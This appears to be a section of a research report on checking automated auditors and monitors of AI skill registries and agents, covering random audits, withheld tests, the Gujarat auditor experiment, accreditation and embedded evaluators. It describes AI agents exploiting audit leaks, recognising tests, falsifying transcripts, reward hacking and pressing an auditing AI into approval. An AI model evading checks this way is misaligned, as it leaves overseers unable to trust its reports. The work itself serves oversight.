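Random manual checks don't depend on the detector's rules, so knowing those rules doesn't help anyone avoid selection. Suppose people examine 2% of a registry's new skills, chosen at random regardless of the scanner's results. If 50 new skills are harmful and each has an independent 2% chance of selection, the chance of examining at least one of them is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With 10 harmful skills the chance is 18%, and with 150 it is 95%. Finding one can help the operator find others that use the same method.

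The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they examine. If they recognise only 30% of well-concealed ones, the chance of finding any of the 50 falls to 26%. It also assumes that each violation is selected independently. If one author wrote all 50, and the operator selects 2% of authors and examines all their work, the chance of finding any is 2%.

Checking 2% of ClawHub's June listings would mean examining about 1,300 skills, and the same reviewers may have to handle the scanner's flags. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models firms that adapt to a regulator's AI monitoring and finds that a partial investment in monitoring can create a backlog instead of deterring violations. When the people reviewing flags have little time, the detector's false-positive rate matters as much as its ability to find violations.

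Random checks also need a large enough penalty to deter anyone. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) calculates that the penalty must be at least 9 times the gain from cheating if the chance of detection is 10%, and 19 times if it is 5%. At 2%, the same formula gives 49 times. An anonymous author who can replace a banned account in minutes loses very little from a ban, so random checks may find that author's skills without discouraging the author from publishing more.

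Repeated violations are easier to deter than a single one. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which proposes checks on companies that train models for customers, considers an auditor who examines 10 of 200 items at random. If one item is bad, the penalty must exceed 19 times the gain. If ten are bad, 1.45 times the gain is enough, because the auditor has a 41% chance of selecting at least one of them.

The audited party also must not find out whether it will be audited before it acts. Suppose an agent would gain 12 units from a violation and can give up 1 to learn whether an audit is coming. It can then violate only when there is no audit, and this leaves it better off unless the provider audits at least 92% of the time, however large the penalty. Gans and Holden therefore warn that rare audits with severe penalties are the most vulnerable to advance knowledge.

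Leaks about which tasks will be audited also make the audit's estimate of the violation rate unreliable. In *Blindfold*, Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026) simulated an auditor that checked 20% of an agent's tasks while the agent knew which ones. The agent attempted a violation in 79.2% of all tasks, but the audited tasks gave an estimate of 0%. They prove that random checks give unbiased estimates for every possible agent only if nothing the agent sees before acting depends on which tasks are selected. Choosing what to audit after the agent has acted meets this condition, but it can't prevent the action. *Blindfold* does not establish that real models exploit such leaks on their own initiative.

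### Withheld tests and checks in ordinary use

A company can tune its model to any test it has seen, so testers keep some items private. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran a double-blind test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unused prompts from an existing safety test. The prompts and the model were encrypted when they entered a secure computing environment, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results.

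Testers can also compare a detector's scores on public and withheld cases of similar difficulty. If it catches 95% of the public cases and 70% of the withheld ones, its developers have probably tuned it to the public cases.

Withholding the test items doesn't help if the audited party can tell a test from ordinary use. A secret driving cycle would have exposed Volkswagen only if the cars' software had failed to recognise it as a test. Checks in ordinary use avoid this problem. A registry operator can download skills through an ordinary user's account and compare them with the versions it scanned. An auditor of a company's model can compare the answers it received with those that customers received. These checks can still miss harm that occurs only under rare conditions.

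Another approach is to make tests look like real tasks. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* analyses an AI system that can't tell them apart. A misaligned system may then reveal itself during a test, or behave well throughout to avoid being caught. If nine in ten tasks are tests, a system that misbehaves on a random task has a 90% chance of doing so in a test. Running several tests strengthens both effects, according to an Oxford Talks abstract for a presentation of this model. Tests may be less convincing in practice, since METR's labelled transcripts include 15 in which models reasoned, unprompted, about the nature of the task.

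### Reporting ordinary and adversarial accuracy separately

If testers report one combined sensitivity for ordinary harmful skills and skills written to evade a scanner, the result depends on how many of each they included. Separate figures let an operator decide which one fits its own registry. A combined figure for crude and subtle attacks on a monitor has the same problem.

*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* scores violations and evasions separately. A run counts as a confirmed reward hack if it reaches the required score and a check of its method confirms the cheating. It counts as an evasion only if a panel that sees just the submission also clears it. In one experiment, agents received the reviewers' feedback and could try again for up to five rounds.

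The number of rounds matters because each attempt gives the adversary another chance to pass. Testers who report an adversarial result should therefore state what the adversary knew about the detector, how many attempts it had and whether it saw the outcome of each attempt. The result covers only the adversaries that testers tried or constructed, and a more capable one might do better.

### What to keep secret

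Operators have a reason to keep a detector's rules secret, because skill authors who can read them can adapt faster. But secrecy gives limited protection if a registry publishes the scanner's result for every skill, since authors can learn from those results. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. In the MCP registry census, for example, readers can tell that the upper limit on tool poisoning is too low only because Kraishan reported how many tool descriptions the scanner extracted.

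The theory supports keeping the selection of audits and the test data secret. In Gans and Holden's model, agents must understand the audit rates and penalties for the penalties to deter them. Zhu and colleagues' result holds even if the agent knows the rule for selecting audits, as long as it can't predict the selection itself. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues require private labelled data. An operator can replace a random selection or a set of test cases after a leak much more easily than it can rebuild a detector.

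Outsiders can also verify a selection without knowing it in advance. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, the audited party commits to its items before the draw, and others can later recompute which ones the draw should have selected. The audited party therefore can't substitute a more favourable sample unnoticed. This check doesn't show whether the party left harmful items off the list.

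On this reasoning, operators should publish their definitions of harm, their coverage and their error rates, but keep upcoming selections and unused test cases private. Detection rules are a harder case because an operator that has just discovered a gap has good reason to fix it before describing it, but permanent secrecy would force outsiders to rely on the operator's own account. Giving independent testers confidential access is a compromise, and its value to the public depends on what the testers may publish. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score for Gemini, although a score would not have revealed the prompts.

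## Who checks the auditors

People usually check an automated auditor by comparing its results with human labels or another program's results, which can also be wrong. Adding someone to check those doesn't end the problem, because that person can be wrong too. In practice the chain of checks can be short, because each round can be much smaller than the one before and some evidence doesn't depend on any auditor's judgement.

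### Where the checking can stop

Suppose a scanner examines 65,000 skills, a team of people labels 1,000 of them, and a second team relabels 100 of those without seeing the first labels. If the second team finds five mistakes, the first team's error rate is probably between 2% and 11%, an estimate that needs only a tenth as many labels as the first round.

Whether that is accurate enough depends on how rare the problem is. Take the detector from the first section, which catches 80 of 100 harmful items and flags 5% of 900 harmless ones. If labellers get 5% of each group wrong, they will label 140 items as harmful, including 45 that are harmless. The detector will flag about 78 of the 140, so its measured sensitivity will be 56% instead of 80%. Even if the labellers get only 1% wrong, the figure will be 74%. When harm is rare, a few mistakes among the many harmless items can distort the result,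 so it is worth checking every item that the first team labelled harmful.

Readers don't have to take the last round of labels on trust if the labellers publish the items, the labels and their reasons. Anyone who doubts a label can then read the same files. This includes a flagged skill's author, who has a strong motive to find a false accusation.

People can also observe some outcomes without relying on the auditor or the audited party. Earlier sections described bait passwords leaving a test container, agents' attacks recorded in the target company's logs, and a car's emissions measured on the road. This works only for harm that leaves a trace somewhere else.

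Where neither is possible, several checkers are better than one if they make different mistakes and have different interests. A skill's author benefits from a clean result, while a company that sells scanners may benefit from an alarming one. A label that both accept is stronger evidence than one accepted by two scanner companies.

### The Gujarat experiment

The effect of an auditor's interests has been hard to measure, but a field experiment on pollution did so. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain highly polluting factories must send the state regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. The experiment covered 473 plants, and the researchers randomly assigned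 about half to the new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers, not the plant, chose the auditor, and did so at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
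- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at plants under the old system, whose auditors didn't know this might happen. Regression results for eight pollutants imply the following rates.

| | Old system | New system |
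|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to repeat measurements | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Under the old system, 44.3% of readings actually exceeded the limit, but auditors reported only 15.5% of readings as over it, so they caught at most 35% of violations. Under the new system, they caught at most 86%.

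The pattern of the old readings suggests that auditors invented many of them. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, which made a plant look compliant but not suspiciously clean. Only 19% of the repeat measurements were in that range.

Firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution for plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. Plants under the new system also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

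Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Repeat measurements, for instance, would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired.

### Which parts carry over to software

Repeat checks carry over best from factory audits to software. They are easier for software in one way, because a saved skill stays the same while a factory's emissions vary from day to day. But running the same scanner again will usually reproduce its mistakes, so the repeat check needs people or a different method.

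Random assignment prevents a plant from choosing a lenient auditor. A company can search for a lenient automated auditor far more easily, by trying different models, prompts and thresholds and publishing the most favourable result. If each of ten set-ups has an independent 10% chance of wrongly clearing a product, there is a 65% chance that at least one will clear it. Fixing the set-up before anyone sees the results prevents this, and so does letting an outside body choose it.

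Payment influences only the people who build and sell a scanner. A registry could pay suppliers from a common fund and give bonuses for accuracy on repeat checks. It would have to score misses and false alarms separately, because if harm is rare in the registry, a supplier could otherwise earn the bonus with a scanner that never flags anything.

The biggest difference between the Gujarat auditors and automated scanners is why they make mistakes. The auditors could measure pollution properly, and did so much more often when the incentives changed. A scanner that misses a malicious instruction usually can't recognise it. Better incentives may persuade its supplier to invest in improvements, but the improvements may not work.

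An AI system can still persuade the software auditing it to give a favourable verdict. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes a test of 150 cases in which one AI system had to justify a decision, such as approving a model for release, and another audited it. The evidence in each case fell slightly short of what the policy required. When the audited system could reply to the auditor's first verdict, the auditor changed from objecting to approving in about 12% of cases, although the reply contained no new evidence. Reminding the auditor to stay independent cut this to 4%.

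The auditor made no wrong approvals in the 25 cases where the audited system couldn't reply. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since a true wrong-approval rate of 12% would also produce none in 25 cases about 4% of the time. One possible safeguard is to let the auditor drop an objection only if it receives new evidence or explains why the objection no longer matters. This rule would also block some legitimate corrections, because a better explanation of the same facts can be a good reason to change a verdict.

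### Accreditation and proficiency testing

Testing laboratories have long had a similar problem, because their customers usually can't tell whether a result is right. One answer is accreditation, in which an outside body inspects a laboratory's staff, equipment, methods and records against a standard, commonly ISO/IEC 17025. Accreditation shows that the laboratory can do the work, but not that any particular result is correct.

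Proficiency testing checks the results. An organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their answers with an assigned value, often using the score

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / standard deviation set for the test.

If the assigned value is 5.0, the standard deviation is 0.25 and a laboratory reports 5.6, its z score is 2.4. Organisers commonly accept scores between −2 and 2, treat scores below −3 or above 3 as failures, and treat the rest as warnings.

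Laboratories may take extra care with a sample they know is a test. In a blind test, the organiser disguises the sample as ordinary work, so the test also covers how the laboratory receives, records and reports it. US rules for medical laboratories instead require staff to handle proficiency test samples like patients' samples, and forbid sending the test samples to another laboratory for analysis.

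An equivalent for skill scanners would need several things:

- The organiser needs new test skills with labels that people have checked, both harmful and harmless. Suppliers may have tuned their scanners on public ones.
- The skills should arrive through ordinary accounts and look like ordinary submissions.
- The harmful ones must be unable to hurt anyone who installs them. They could, for instance, send only fake data to an address that the organiser controls.
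- Scanners should not see one another's results during the test. ClawHub's automated review receives other scanners' results as input, so its verdict would not be its own work.
- Suppliers need a new test after each significant update, because a pass applies to one version.

The test also needs many more samples than a laboratory test. A laboratory reports a number, so even one sample shows how far off it is, while a scanner may give only a yes or no. If a scanner must catch at least four of five harmful skills to pass, one that catches only 60% of them on average would still pass about a third of the time. If it had to catch at least 80 of 100, it would almost never pass.

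To test monitors of agent transcripts, an AI company could give an outside organiser the right to insert synthetic attacks into its records, as GovAI's recommendations on such attacks would allow. To test auditing agents, the organiser would need models with planted behaviours and clean models with similar training. These models cost more to make than skills, so the tests would probably be smaller and their results less precise.

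### The case for accredited firms

Accreditation for AI assessors became a topic of debate in autumn 2026. On 29 September, the White House released an accord in which large AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same pledge with assessments of very different quality.

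Desai proposes minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of assessors' work. An assessor that helped design a company's safeguards, for example, should not judge them. Desai heads Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from such rules, but that does not make the gaps in the accord less important.

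Gujarat shows that formal qualifications are not enough. Under the old system, auditors needed certificates, which the regulator renewed every two years. Team members had to have relevant degrees, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for false reports. The auditors' readings were still badly wrong, because plants chose and paid their own auditors and hardly anyone repeated the measurements.

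Desai welcomes a new service that combines an accountant's examination of a company's controls, a certification for AI agents, and quarterly technical tests. Regular retesting is better than a single certificate, but a registry that grows as fast as ClawHub may need its scanners tested more often.

Badly designed rules can also produce audits that change little. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US non-profit, says that a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools seems too narrow to have meaningfully changed what employers do. CDT also warns that third-party assessment could overlook the most important risks or protect AI companies more than the public. This can happen when a company presents a narrow audit as a general endorsement.

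### How outside evaluators work with AI companies

METR, which says it is funded by donations, now does much of the outside checking at leading AI companies. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported commitments of around $71 million over six months. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but that companies have given it access and free use of their models.

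Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, but they depended on the company to cover the large cost of running the AI analysts. Their investigation covered seven questions but left out earlier incidents during training, the later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes. Readers therefore can't use the report to judge whether OpenAI has solved the problem.

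OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information, but the investigators could describe their scope and terms and tell readers whether important information was missing. They said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text.

METR had asked for more access than that in July. As The Decoder reported, it wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, the investigators got transcripts and answers from staff but could not run the internal model behind most of the agents. METR's later proposal sets out three subjects on which it wants companies to help produce public evidence:

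- incidents inside the company, including whether training may hide signs of worse misbehaviour
- whether the company's own agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them
- how much AI is speeding up the development of more capable AI.

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six people received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it uses evaluators instead of publishing everything because some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training.

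Those are real reasons, and evaluators can leak information too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But limits on publication also make an evaluator's conclusions harder to check. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to the report. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore tell roughly how much they are taking on trust, but they can't judge the missing evidence themselves.

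Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that publishing evidence and methods allows outsiders to evaluate the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell a careful investigation from a friendly one. Cotra, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, acknowledges that the team described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code. Without these, other researchers can't rerun the AI analysts, which made the mistakes described in an earlier section.

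### Whether embedded evaluators are independent

Critics doubt that auditors who work inside a company can remain independent of it. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects auditors to make friends with the staff and then find it hard to be critical. But he also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and it is hard to have that access without forming relationships.

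Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of these employees.

METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public, which counts against the idea that it approves whatever the company does. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, though it considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. But one disagreement can't show how often METR would miss or soften a problem. The objection about authority also stands, because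 an evaluator that may lose its access has a reason to avoid conflict even if it takes no money.

Of the four parts of the new system in Gujarat, the arrangement has only separate funding. The company chooses its evaluator, no second team routinely repeats a random part of the work, and nobody rewards accuracy. A second evaluator with the same access could re-examine a random fifth of METR's findings and publish how many it confirmed, without the company having to release the confidential evidence. This seems feasible because Anthropic already works with other evaluators.

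Models may also behave differently with embedded evaluators than with ordinary customers. Krywko reports that Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, found that frontier models gave more cautious answers when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI company, though the effect was small on average. Evaluators can guard against this by running some tests through accounts that look like those of ordinary customers.

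### Government evaluators

A government evaluator would not need the company's invitation. As of 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals to regulate advanced AI, none of which was law (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

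This would fix part of the problem with Gujarat's old system, because companies could no longer choose or dismiss their evaluators. Government evaluators could still become too close to the staff they work beside, and their automated tools would have the same error rates as anyone else's. They would also need repeat checks and published validation results.

### What a validation report should disclose

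Readers of an auditor's results need enough information to find the weak points in its validation. Diakopoulos observes that a sound method makes findings harder for the audited party to dispute, and that strong audits are clear about their scope, thresholds and limits. The table pairs each item a validation report should include with a case that shows why it matters.

| What to disclose | Why it matters |
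|---|---|
| The written definition of a problem, with borderline examples | Leaving out "suspicious" skills cut the share of bad ones on ClawHub from 38.1% to 0.3% |
| The auditor's version, model, prompt and threshold, and the date of the test | A new version of one LLM judge gave 93% of research proposals the same score |
| Where the test cases came from and how testers chose them | Cisco's skill scanner caught 29% of malicious skills in one study and 91% in another |
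| Which test cases the developers had already used | Two fixes to Agent Detector turned five of its test cases into development data |
| Who labelled the cases, what they could see, and how often they first disagreed | Reviewers of faulty AI benchmarks could see the LLM judges' output and may have repeated the judges' misses |
| Sensitivity and specificity with the underlying counts, and the prevalence expected in use | The same monitor has an F1 of 0.86 if half of transcripts are bad and 0.03 if one in a thousand is |
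| How many cases the auditor couldn't read, in whole or in part | The MCP registry census could not scan a third of the listed servers |
| What people found in a sample of unflagged cases, and how many cases each one represents | Two missed problems in 120 files implied about 4,100 files with missed problems |
| Results on clean cases | AuditBench has no clean models, so it can't show how often an auditing agent makes false accusations |
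| Results for the whole system, including summaries and human review | An auditing agent usually scored single transcripts correctly, but its report exposed only one of three saboteurs |
| Who produced the records, and how testers checked that they were complete and unaltered | OpenAI's first set of transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity in the Hugging Face attack, and agents had falsified parts of others |
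| Whether the audited party could recognise the test | Volkswagen's cars ran their emissions controls fully only when software detected a laboratory test |
| Who chose and paid the auditor, what the scope left out, and whether redactions affected the conclusions | Auditors whom Gujarat's plants chose and paid reported at most 35% of the readings above the legal limit |
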